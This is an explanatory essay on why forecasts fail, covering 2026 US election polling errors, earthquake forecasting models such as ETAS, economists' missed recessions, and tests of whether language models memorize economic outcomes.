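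Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris as saying on the morning of the election that a polling miss like those of the 2018 and 2022 midterms would give Democrats 54 of the 100 Senate seats, while one like those of recent presidential elections would leave them with 50, short of a majority. Democrats won 56 seats, more than in either scenario.

### Correcting the last mistake

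The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the US pollsters' professional body, reviews the polls after each presidential election. It measures errors on the lead (the gap between the two main candidates), and these are about twice as large as errors on one candidate's share. The following figures come from AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) and cover polls for all offices in the last two weeks before the election.

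| Year | Average error on the lead | Average overstatement of Democrats' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 2020 | 5.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 2024 | 3.3 points | 2.7 points |

In 2016 the national polls were accurate, but polls in a few decisive states overstated Hillary Clinton's position. Reviewers suspected that many pollsters had failed to adjust their samples for education. Most had started to do so by 2020, when 92% of 317 state polls that reported their adjustments included education. Yet *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that the error in the national polls that year was the highest in 40 years.

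The reviewers ruled out several explanations, including voters who decided late and Trump supporters who hid their views from interviewers. Telephone and online polls erred in the same direction. At least some of the error came from people who did not respond, but the reviewers could not establish exactly how, because nobody knows how those people voted.

Many pollsters then adjusted their samples to match how people had voted in the previous election. The 2024 polls were more accurate, but they underestimated Republicans for the third presidential election in a row. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 people and found that Trump voters were still underrepresented among those who responded. The bias was about two-thirds as strong as in 2016.

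In 2026 the polls erred the other way. Morris reports that they put Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, while the party was on course to win by about 14. Across all the races Morris examined, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. An early count by the Pew Research Center, reported in *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), found that Democrats did at least 2 points better than their polls in 23 of 27 races for senator and governor.

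Morris, who also publishes polls, blames the rules pollsters use to decide which respondents will vote. In Morris's autumn polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15 points, which was close to the result. The pollsters who relied most on people's past voting seem to have done worst. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, suggests that corrections for earlier misses may have helped cause this one. That is plausible, but Pew warned in its first analysis that it was too early to identify the cause.

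Unlike weather services, which soon find out whether a correction has worked, US pollsters get a national test only every two years, and by then different people may vote and different people may refuse to answer polls. This is probably one reason decades of corrections have produced so little overall improvement.

Polls can miss by the same amount in two races and pick the right winner in only one. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that, based on early counts, polls missed the margin by 9.4 points in both Georgia's Senate race and the Texas governor's race. In Georgia, the polls had the Democrat ahead by 8.6 points, and he won by 18. In Texas, they had the Republican ahead by 2.3 points, and the Democrat won by 7.1.

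### Models and betting markets in 2026

Despite the polling error, most forecasters gave the winning party a high probability. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final odds. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, one of the models compared. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities.

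| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (model) | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| Decision Desk HQ (model) | 84% | not listed |
| The Economist (model) | 92–93% | about 50% |

Control of the Senate had been much less certain months earlier, in August, when Nate Silver, who runs Silver Bulletin, described it as close to a toss-up. Democrats were already strong favourites to win the House by then.

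Morris ranks the forecasters by Brier score, but with only one result per chamber, the ranking adds no information to the table. Democrats won both chambers, so whoever gave them the highest probability scored best, and someone who had said 100% on a hunch would have come first.

Individual races are a better test. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the campaign. The markets did better near election day, as the polls and forecasts went out of date. Traders can react within minutes to news that pollsters have not had time to measure.

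### How many elections does it take to judge a forecaster?

The United States elects a president once every four years, so evidence on presidential forecasts builds up slowly. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, argue that there are too few elections to show whether the published probabilities are reliable. In an article republished by The Independent (Uganda), Grimmer writes that finding out could take decades, centuries or millennia, even under assumptions that favour the forecasters.

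A simple calculation shows why it can take so long to tell which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the favourite has a 70% chance in every election, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. When the favourite wins, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07. When the favourite loses, it is worse by 0.13. On average the first forecaster gains only 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per election, while luck typically moves the difference by about 0.09. The expected advantage reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after about 336 elections, or more than 1,300 years at one election every four years. If the second forecaster always says 50%, it still takes about 84 elections.

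Defenders of forecasting can reply that state and congressional races provide many more cases. About 35 Senate seats are contested every two years, so collecting 336 races would take only about 20 years, and House and governors' races add more. Forecasters can also compare predicted vote shares with the results, which reveals errors even when they picked the right winner. The 608 races that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied were enough to show that published margins of error are too narrow.

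Forecasts of individual races can be tested against many results, but there are fewer useful tests than races. Many seats are so safe that anyone can score well on them, and races in the same year share errors. The probability that a party will win the presidency or a chamber is harder to test. It depends heavily on how large an error the forecaster expects all the races to share, and each election provides only one new example of that error, however many races it includes.

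## Why can nobody say when an earthquake will strike?

Unlike election forecasters, seismologists have no fixed date to work towards, and they cannot directly measure the forces that will set off an earthquake. The US Geological Survey (USGS) says that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake and that it does not expect to know how in the foreseeable future.

Seismologists use "prediction" more narrowly than most people do. The USGS requires a prediction to state the date and time, the place and the magnitude. *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting* (Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in San Francisco at 3 p.m. on 15 July 2050. A forecast gives the odds for a region and a period, such as a 20% chance of magnitude 6 or above in Southern California within 30 years. Officials could evacuate a city if they had a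 reliable prediction. A 30-year forecast can't tell them when to evacuate, but it can guide building codes and insurance rates.

### What nobody can measure

Most earthquakes happen when two blocks of rock that friction has held in place suddenly slip past each other along a fault. The slow movement of the Earth's plates adds stress over decades or centuries, and the fault slips where the stress overcomes the friction. To calculate when that will happen, seismologists would need to know the stress and friction along the whole fault, kilometres underground, and they have nothing like the daily observations that weather services collect. Mousavi and colleagues describe many of the relevant quantities as unknown or even unknowable. They add that small changes underground can greatly change earthquake activity, and that faults behave unpredictably even in the laboratory.

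Even after an earthquake, scientists have to infer from recordings made elsewhere how the fault slipped, as Zhu (2026) notes in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*. More than one answer fits the data, and the details may stay unclear for days. Researchers can sometimes locate built-up stress without being able to say when it will be released. UC Riverside's *Latest News for September 4th, 2026* announced one such method, which identifies where stress has been building along major faults.

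Even if we knew that a rupture was about to start, we might not be able to predict how large the earthquake would be. On one view, a large earthquake begins as a small one that keeps growing. Slip on one patch of the fault adds stress to the next patch. If that patch is already close to slipping, the rupture continues, and otherwise it stops. The final magnitude would then depend on the state of the fault far ahead of the rupture, which no measurement at the starting point could reveal.

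The opposing view is that large earthquakes have their own preparation phase, such as slow slip over a wide area before the fast rupture. Zhu lists chains of small earthquakes, slow slip and fluid movement as possible ways for a rupture to begin, and says scientists still disagree about them. Seismologists have also compared the first seconds of shaking from small and large earthquakes, with conflicting results.

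### Patterns across many earthquakes

Earthquakes are much more regular in large numbers than one at a time. The Gutenberg–Richter law gives the number *N* of earthquakes per year that reach at least magnitude *M*:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*.

Here *a* depends on how active the region is, and *b* is usually close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude. The energy of an earthquake rises about 32-fold with each unit. Suppose a region has 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4, 100 of magnitude 5, 10 of magnitude 6 and one of magnitude 7. The magnitude 7 earthquake releases about 69% of the total energy.

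Scientists call a relation like this, in which the same ratio holds at every size, a power law. It makes earthquake energy heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large earthquakes release most of the total. A few quiet decades are therefore poor evidence of the long-run average, because a single earthquake can release more energy than all the others on record.

Aftershocks follow another regular pattern, the Omori–Utsu law. At time *t* after the main earthquake, or mainshock, they arrive at the rate

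*K* ÷ (*t* + *c*)^*p*.

The constant *K* sets the overall number of aftershocks, *c* is short (26 minutes in most of the USGS model's regional settings), and *p* is usually near 1. With *p* = 1, the rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day, and after 100 days it is about a hundredth.

The standard forecasting model combines the two laws. Its name is ETAS, for epidemic-type aftershock sequence, because earthquakes in it trigger further earthquakes much as infected people infect others. The expected rate of earthquakes at time *t* is

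*μ* + the sum over all past earthquakes of *k*(*mᵢ*) × *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*).

The constant *μ* is a background rate. Each past earthquake raises the expected rate above *μ* by an amount *k*, which grows steeply with its magnitude *mᵢ*, multiplied by a factor *g*, which fades with the time since it struck. Aftershocks can trigger more aftershocks. In ETAS simulations, the magnitude of each new earthquake follows the Gutenberg–Richter law, whatever triggered it. A magnitude 4 earthquake can therefore trigger a magnitude 7, but with *b* = 1 only about one in 1,000 triggered earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above will be that large.

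ETAS needs only a catalogue of past earthquakes with their times, places and magnitudes. *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) points out that ETAS describes the statistics of how earthquakes trigger others but does not track the state of any fault.

### Why a hundredfold rise in the odds is still small

Suppose that earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above strike a region once a century on average. USGS turns such a figure into odds by assuming that the rate stays constant. The chance of at least one earthquake in a given period is then

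1 − e^(−rate × time).

If earthquakes occur at an average rate of one per 100 years, the probability of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, which is high enough to justify strict building rules. The probability for a single day is about 1 in 36,500.

Suppose scientists find a warning sign that multiplies the daily chance by 100. That would be a major discovery, but the chance of a large earthquake that day would still be only 1 in 365, or under 0.3%. A sign would have this effect if it appeared before every large earthquake and also on 1% of all days. Over a century it would appear on about 365 days, and a large earthquake would follow on one of them. Researchers who checked only the days before large earthquakes would find the sign every time, but a city that evacuated whenever it appeared would evacuate unnecessarily about 364 times.

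Daily forecasts that made perfect use of this sign would improve on the Brier score of base-rate forecasts by about 0.3%. A sign would have to raise the daily chance of an earthquake more than 18,000-fold to bring it to 50%. Weaker signs can still justify easy precautions, such as checking emergency supplies. But an AI forecaster that raises its estimate for tomorrow to 5% after reading about a possible precursor has almost certainly raised it far too much.

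### Haicheng, Parkfield and L'Aquila

Many seismologists in the 1970s expected to learn how to predict earthquakes. In 1975, after a burst of smaller earthquakes, Chinese officials evacuated people from Haicheng before a large one struck. Mousavi and colleagues call this the high point of that optimism. Nobody predicted the devastating earthquake that struck Tangshan, also in China, the following year. Foreshocks, the smaller earthquakes that sometimes come before a large one, are an unreliable sign because many large earthquakes have none and most small earthquakes are not followed by a bigger one. The USGS states that nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake, which implies that the agency does not count Haicheng.

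Parkfield, on the San Andreas Fault in California, was a fairer test because scientists announced their expectation in advance. According to *Earthquake Prediction*, a page from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network (PNSN), six similar earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there between 1857 and 1966, at fairly regular intervals averaging about 22 years. In 1985 the USGS began a formal prediction experiment, and scientists expected the next earthquake before 1993. They surrounded the fault with instruments, but the earthquake came in 2004, 38 years after the previous one. Zhu notes that the instruments detected no precursors.

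Six earthquakes give only five intervals, which is very little evidence that a fault ruptures regularly. The seismic-gap hypothesis, a broader version of the idea, held that large earthquakes are most likely on stretches of fault that have not had one for a long time. Zhu reports that it failed when researchers tested it on later earthquakes.

The 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in central Italy followed months of small tremors. Prosecutors later charged scientists over assessments they considered misleading, and a court convicted the scientists before an appeal court cleared them. Advising the public was hard because tremors like these can multiply the chance of a large earthquake many times over and still leave it well under 1% on any given day. It would be false to tell people there is no danger, but a warning that a large earthquake is coming would nearly always be wrong. According to Mousavi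 and colleagues, the controversy led Italy to develop a better system for forecasting aftershocks.

### A signal two hours ahead?

In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported what looked like a common warning sign, using a method they describe in *Do earthquakes start with precursory slow aseismic slip* (2024). They collected 3,026 GPS records of ground movement from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above. For each station, they calculated how the ground would move if the fault were already slipping slowly where the earthquake later began, and measured how closely the real movement matched. Noise in a single record would hide such a small movement, so they added all the records together. The total showed slip speeding up over roughly the last two hours before the earthquakes.

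As with polls, adding records together cannot remove an error they all share, and GPS stations in one network share some noise. Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard repeated the analysis after removing this shared noise, and Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture* reports that the two-hour signal disappeared. Bletery and Nocquet (2024) confirmed this result but argued that the correction may also remove real movement of the fault. The claim therefore remains unproven, though nobody has ruled it out.

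A real signal might still be useless for warnings. The Debrief's *Predicting earthquakes hours ahead of time may finally be possible* quotes the Berkeley geophysicist Roland Bürgmann, who doubts that anyone could measure such slip accurately enough before a single earthquake. Scientists have also recorded slow slip without a large earthquake afterward. In the once-a-century region, the chance of a large earthquake in any given two hours is about 1 in 438,000. Even if a sign appeared before every large earthquake, it could cause no more than one false alarm a century if its alarms were to be right at least half the time.

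Claims about AI need the same check. In 2023 UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials* announced that an algorithm had predicted 70% of earthquakes a week ahead in a seven-month trial in China. Judging that hit rate requires knowing how many alarms were false, how large an area each one covered and how small an earthquake counted. In July 2026 TechNews' *預測地震有曙光* described a study that used machine learning to find unusual clusters of small earthquakes weeks to months before some large earthquakes, but not others. The clusters' value as a warning depends on how often they appear when no large earthquake follows.

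### Forecasts made before the earthquakes

Anyone who searches old records after an earthquake can probably find something unusual. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of scientists, avoids this problem by running prospective tests, in which forecasts are fixed before the earthquakes happen. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) analyses CSEP's largest set of forecasts. Between 2007 and 2018, 27 models automatically issued 51,625 forecasts for the next day's earthquakes in California, and 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above occurred.

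Bayona and colleagues focused on the 21 models that covered earthquakes of that size, most of which were versions of ETAS or close relatives. The total number of earthquakes was consistent with 20 of the models' forecasts, and the locations were consistent with 15. One version of ETAS forecast 678 earthquakes over 11 years, and 579 occurred. These results are encouraging, but the test of totals was lenient because it allowed for the way earthquakes cluster. Only two models passed a stricter version that treats earthquakes as independent.

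The models did worst when major activity began. Every forecast was too low on the days when three earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7.2 struck and on the first day of an intense swarm near Brawley in 2012. The forecasts came out at midnight and relied on earlier earthquakes, so they gave a large earthquake very low odds unless the area was already active. After most of these events, more than 80% of the models forecast realistic daily numbers of earthquakes for the next two weeks. But after the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of 2010, aftershocks outnumbered the forecasts for the first two days. A magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Napa in 2014 had no aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or above.

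The models' advantage also varied over time. CSEP compared them with a baseline map of fixed long-term earthquake rates. The best next-day models easily beat the map between January 2009 and September 2010, when two of the large earthquakes set off many aftershocks. From July to October 2012, even the two best models had no statistically significant advantage.

Heavy tails also make shorter forecasts harder. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, divided part of Central Asia into large squares and counted earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or above each week. Over 144 weeks, a version of ETAS implied 0.72 cases of three or more earthquakes in the same square in the same week, but there were six. That version made the common assumption that a week's earthquakes are independent once the forecast has set their expected number. Adding one parameter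 for extra variability raised the expected number of cases to 4.45.

### Has machine learning beaten ETAS?

Neural networks have greatly improved earthquake detection, but forecasting has improved much less. Catalogues made with neural networks can contain ten times as many earthquakes, most of them small ones that older methods missed.

Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, tested five neural models against ETAS on Californian records from 1971 to 2021, and none did better overall. The neural models were competitive in quiet periods but fell behind during large sequences. Unlike the five neural models, ETAS uses the magnitude of each past earthquake. It also uses the whole catalogue, while some of the neural models used as few as the last 20 earthquakes.

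Stockman and colleagues also explain why earlier results looked better. A widely used test on earthquakes near Japan left out November 2010 to December 2011 because its designers regarded the earthquake sequences in those months as outliers. That period includes the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan. The test's designers also mixed training and test periods instead of testing only on earthquakes that came after the training data, which inflated the scores.

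Machine learning has done better in results from 2026, especially where researchers have combined it with the older laws. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, fed the output of ETAS into a neural network. On an Italian sequence from 2016 and 2017, the combination forecast the timing of earthquakes better than either method alone, provided that the catalogue included small earthquakes. It did not consistently forecast their magnitudes better than the Gutenberg–Richter law. One would expect this if a rupture's size is not yet determined when it starts, although the catalogue may just lack the relevant information.

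Zhu's model, QuakeGen, uses the same kind of AI as image generators to draw maps of likely aftershocks. Zhu tested it on 80 mainshocks from 2024 and 2025, giving it the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks after each. QuakeGen placed aftershocks along the fault that had slipped, while the model USGS uses for public forecasts spread them in a rough circle. QuakeGen's typical forecast of the number of aftershocks in the first 30 days was 11% too high, and the USGS model's was 37% too low.

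QuakeGen's advantage over versions of ETAS tuned to two areas of southern California was small, and Zhu describes the result as a match. QuakeGen also forecast too few aftershocks for the largest earthquake in the test, a magnitude 8.8 off Kamchatka, because its training data contained few earthquakes of that size. Zhu kept the test earthquakes out of the training data but ran the test after they had happened, so it provides weaker evidence than a test on future earthquakes would.

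Speed may be the more practical gain. The British Geological Survey's *New research shows artificial intelligence earthquake tools forecast aftershock risk in seconds* describes models that forecast about as well as ETAS and produce their results almost instantly.

Small samples make it easy to overstate an improvement. In Alim's study, a neural network appeared to beat a simpler statistical model by 3.4%, but the whole advantage came from one square in one week, out of 4,420 combinations of square and week. Another model, QuakeGPT, had an easier test than real earthquakes would provide. Its developers trained it on artificial earthquakes from their own simulator and tested it on more from the same simulator, according to *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (2026).

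### Maps, aftershock odds and early warning

None of these models can predict when the next mainshock will strike, but seismologists can help in other ways. Hazard maps show how likely strong shaking is in each place over the coming decades. Where historical records are too short to show how often earthquakes happen, the USGS can estimate the rate from the fault's movement. If a fault builds up 2 centimetres of slip a year, and an earthquake of a certain size releases 2 metres, such earthquakes should strike about once a century. Engineers designing a building to stand for 50 years don't need to know the date of the next one.

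Agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States issue aftershock forecasts covering days to months. Italy's system, which has run since 2013, calculates the odds for the coming week every midnight and again after any earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or above. Rescue teams can use these odds to decide whether to enter damaged buildings. For an AI forecaster, a recent large earthquake nearby is the clearest reason to depart from the long-term rate, and an official aftershock forecast is the best guide to how far to depart from it.

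Early warning systems work only after a rupture has begun. Seismometers near the fault detect the first waves, and computers estimate the location and magnitude and send alerts, which travel much faster than the shaking. PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk, gives a warning time of a few seconds to more than a minute. If the damaging waves travel at 3.5 kilometres per second and the system needs 8 seconds to issue an alert, a city 100 kilometres away would get about 20 seconds, enough to stop a train or get under a table. A town 20 kilometres away would get no warning, because the shaking would arrive in about 6 seconds, before the alert.

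## Why do economists miss recessions?

Economists usually recognise a recession only once it is under way. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) defines a recession as a calendar year of falling gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything a country produces. It compares GDP growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with the average forecast in a monthly survey of private-sector economists.

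GDP fell in 153 of 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12%. In April of the year before, the average forecast predicted a recession in only five of those 153.

| When economists made the forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other cases | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
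| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

The economists' forecasts from the April before were right 1,150 times, while forecasting growth for every country in every year would have been right 1,153 times. International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff did no better, foreseeing six of the 153 recessions.

Loungani had found much the same in 2001. *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, a 2002 letter from the San Francisco Fed by Loungani and Trehan, describes that study, which covered 72 recessions up to 1999. In 70 of them, economists were still forecasting growth the April before. The two studies use the same survey and share some years, so each only partly confirms the other. Recessions also come in clusters, and 40 of the 153 in the later study happened in 2009, after the global financial crisis. One shared surprise can cause many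 missed forecasts, as it can with Senate races in a single election.

These counts are a harsh test because the economists gave a single figure for growth rather than a probability. An economist who forecasts the average outcome can hide a real risk, as AI weather models do when they miss heat records. If GDP has a 30% chance of falling by 2% and a 70% chance of growing by 3%, the average forecast is 1.5% growth. If GDP then fell, the study would record a missed recession. An and colleagues found that economists also underestimated booms, as one would expect if they were forecasting averages.

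### How errors grow with the horizon

Central banks publish their own error records. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025), summer forecasts of US growth between 2005 and 2024 typically missed by 1.7 percentage points for the same year, 1.8 for the next year and 2.2 for the year after that. Forecasts for a year already half over were only slightly more accurate than forecasts for the next year.

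Because of these errors, there is some chance of a recession even when the forecast is for growth. If an economist forecasts growth of 1.8% for next year, and errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1.8 points, there is about a 16% chance that GDP will fall.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with a baseline, a simple statistical model that predicts each quantity only from its own past values. The table expresses the results as skill.

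| Horizon | Typical error for inflation | Skill for inflation | Skill for GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.2 points | about 70% | about 70% |
| One year | 2.4 points | about 17% | about 23% |
| Two years | 3.3 points | about 0 | about 0 |
| Three years | 3.4 points | about 0 | about 0 |

The inflation errors come mostly from the years after the pandemic. The typical error in forecasts made one year ahead was 0.6 points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. Bank staff attribute about half of that miss to energy prices, which rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine.

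Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) accept in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that some of the shocks were unpredictable, but argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly. Its errors kept growing in the same direction, which was evidence that the old pattern had broken. An outside evaluation, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. Both findings can be right, because the benchmarks may also have been slow to react.

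### The missing recession of 2023 and the odds in 2026

Economists also forecast recessions that never come. In late 2022 many of them expected a US recession in 2023, but the economy kept growing. Even in June 2023, Federal Reserve officials' median forecast for growth that year was only 1.0%. By September they had raised it to 2.1% (Federal Reserve, 2023).

An economist who had given a 60% chance to a recession that didn't happen would have a Brier score of 0.36 for that year, while a forecast of the 12% base rate would have scored 0.014. As with presidential elections, we can't tell from one miss whether 60% was unreasonable, and it would take decades to collect ten such forecasts for one country.

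Recession odds also changed a lot in 2026. The Chinese finance site JRJ reports that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey put the chance of a US recession within 12 months at 33% in April, about a month into the war between the United States and Iran, and at 25% in July. On 8 November, the prediction market Kalshi announced that its odds of a recession in 2026 had fallen to nearly zero, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026). The odds dropped partly because Kalshi's question covered only 2026, which had less than eight weeks left, while the survey asked about a full year.

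At the end of November, another survey asked economists when the next US recession would start, and the most common answer was 2029 or later (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026). Someone could give that answer knowing only how often recessions start. If a recession starts in one year out of eight, the chance that none will start in 2027 or 2028 is (7/8)², or 77%.

*The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026) reported a warning from the consultancy Oxford Economics that the boom was creating the conditions for the next downturn. Such a warning may be useful, but nobody can score its accuracy without a date or a probability.

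### Late data and changing causes

Economists must estimate the present before they can forecast the future. When the Bank of England makes a forecast, its complete official figures end two quarters earlier, and its staff fill the gap with surveys, monthly data and statistical models. This is a much worse starting point than a weather service has, and it helps explain why economists had still not forecast 69 of the 153 recessions by April of the year they happened.

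Statisticians also revise the figures as more information arrives. The Bank judges its growth forecasts against estimates made three years later where it can, and its recent forecasts look worse against those than against the first estimates. A first estimate can show a small fall in GDP that revisions later change to a small rise. An economist may therefore be wrong about whether the economy is shrinking now, even with a perfect understanding of how recessions develop.

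Past recessions are an uncertain guide because their causes differ. In January 1990, economists expected US growth of 2.5% in 1991. According to Loungani and Trehan, the forecast stayed above 2% until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and by the start of 1991 economists were forecasting a mild recession. Loungani and Trehan also suggest that US output might not have fallen in 2001 without the attacks of 11 September. If the economists in the November 2026 survey are right, the next recession will probably follow a collapse in AI spending, which has no close precedent. Policy changes can also alter the relationships that economic models rely on, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

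The age of an expansion doesn't help much with timing either. Loungani and Trehan cite research finding that postwar US expansions were no more likely to end as they grew older, but recessions were more likely to end the longer they lasted. This makes recoveries much easier to forecast. Forecasts made at the start of a recovery year missed growth in industrialised countries by about 0.3 percentage points on average, compared with almost 2 points for those made at the start of a recession year. Economists mostly assume that a recession will end within a year, and they are usually right, though the British recession of 1991–92 lasted longer.

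### Why a good warning sign is wrong most of the time

Suppose that a recession starts in one year out of eight, and that a warning sign appears before 80% of recessions but also in 20% of the other years. Over 800 years, 100 recessions would start. The sign would appear before 80 of them and would give 140 false alarms in the other 700 years. The chance of a recession when the sign appears is therefore

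80 ÷ (80 + 140) = 36%.

When the sign is absent, the chance of a recession is 20 ÷ 580, or about 3%. The sign is valuable, because forecasts that used it properly would have a skill of about 20% over the base rate. But an economist who had to answer yes or no should still say "no recession" every time, because a recession would be more likely than not when the sign appears only if the sign's false alarm rate fell below 11.4%.

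Economists also have too few recessions to measure these rates well. At one recession every eight years, it takes 80 years to observe ten. If the sign appeared before eight of the ten, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Data from other countries add cases, but the causes of recessions there may differ, and many countries fall into recession together.

The economists in An and colleagues' study gave 13 recession warnings in April of the year before, and five (38%) were right, about the same share as for the imaginary sign. But they gave so few warnings that they caught only 3% of recessions, while the sign would have caught 80%.

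### Reasons to stay near the consensus

Economists may be this cautious partly because a false alarm can hurt their reputation more than a correct warning helps it. An economist who misses a recession that everyone else also missed doesn't stand out. Loungani and Trehan cite a study of three countries, which found that individual forecasts depended strongly on the previous month's consensus. They also quote the forecaster Gary Shilling: "Most economists are paid to be cheerleaders."

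Incentives probably don't explain most of the misses. IMF staff and private economists have different employers and clients, yet their forecasts fail in nearly the same way. Both groups also underestimate booms, which forecasters rewarded for optimism would have no reason to do.

Another possibility is that forecasters revise their forecasts too slowly. If they used all new information as soon as it arrived, nobody could predict their next revision from the last one. But An and colleagues found that when economists raised or lowered a growth forecast by one point between October and April, they tended to move it another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. The pattern was much weaker in recession years, when economists revised their forecasts faster, so slowness alone can't explain the missed recessions.

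Staying near the consensus can also be good forecasting. Averaging forecasts, like averaging polls, cancels out some individual mistakes. The Bank of England's report quotes Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, as saying that individual forecasters rarely beat the consensus for long. An economist should depart from it only with good evidence.

### What can be predicted in the economy

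Some economic quantities are much easier to predict than recessions. The Bank of England's current-quarter forecasts have high skill, especially for inflation, because some of the quarter's monthly figures are already available. Economists call these estimates of the present nowcasts.

Nowcasts of growth may be less impressive in ordinary times. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built nowcasts of US growth from 11 monthly indicators for 2012 to 2024. With the two most extreme quarters of the pandemic left out, the nowcasts did no better than the average of past growth. For US inflation, the nowcasts had less than half the error of the past average. The Bank's advantage on growth owed much to the pandemic, when its staff could allow for events that a model based on past GDP could not.

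Economists' models have famously failed to predict exchange rates. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested models that relied on factors such as money supplies, interest rates and trade balances. At horizons of one to twelve months, the models did no better than a forecast of no change. Meese and Rogoff had given the models the actual later values of those factors, so poor forecasts of the inputs could not explain the failure.

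The direction of share prices over the next day or week is also very hard to predict, partly because traders act on any reliable sign until it stops being profitable. The size of the moves, called volatility, is more predictable. Large moves in either direction tend to cluster, so a turbulent week makes another more likely. Suppose a shock raises the variance of daily returns (the average squared move) to twice its normal level, and 3% of the excess fades each trading day. About half of the excess would remain after 23 trading days. A bank could use this forecast to set aside more money for possible losses without knowing whether prices would rise or fall.

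### Have language models learned economics or remembered the answers?

Economists usually test a forecasting method on past data, using only what was known at the time. This is difficult with a language model, because its training text may describe what happened next.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured how much models had memorized by giving seven of them only the date of a quarter and asking whether US growth had been above 2%. They calculated how often each model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen strong quarter than to a weak one. Guessing should give 50%, and the seven models reached 66 to 83%. Some of that may not be memory, because models whose training text ended before most of the quarters still reached as much as 64%, apparently through broad associations with dates and eras. But six of the seven did clearly better than a set of models whose training text could not have included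 the answers, when compared on the same quarters.

A common remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) show that this may not work. They gave models figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, told them not to use any other knowledge from after an early cutoff date, and asked for a forecast. They then moved the forecast date far into the future but kept the figures and the cutoff the same. A model that followed the instruction should have given the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the tested models did.

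Researchers can also control what goes into the training data. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) trained a model first on artificial data, then on economic figures as they stood at the time, before later revisions. The model beat a simple baseline on about 80% of the combinations of economic series and forecast horizon they tested. However, it works only with numbers, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

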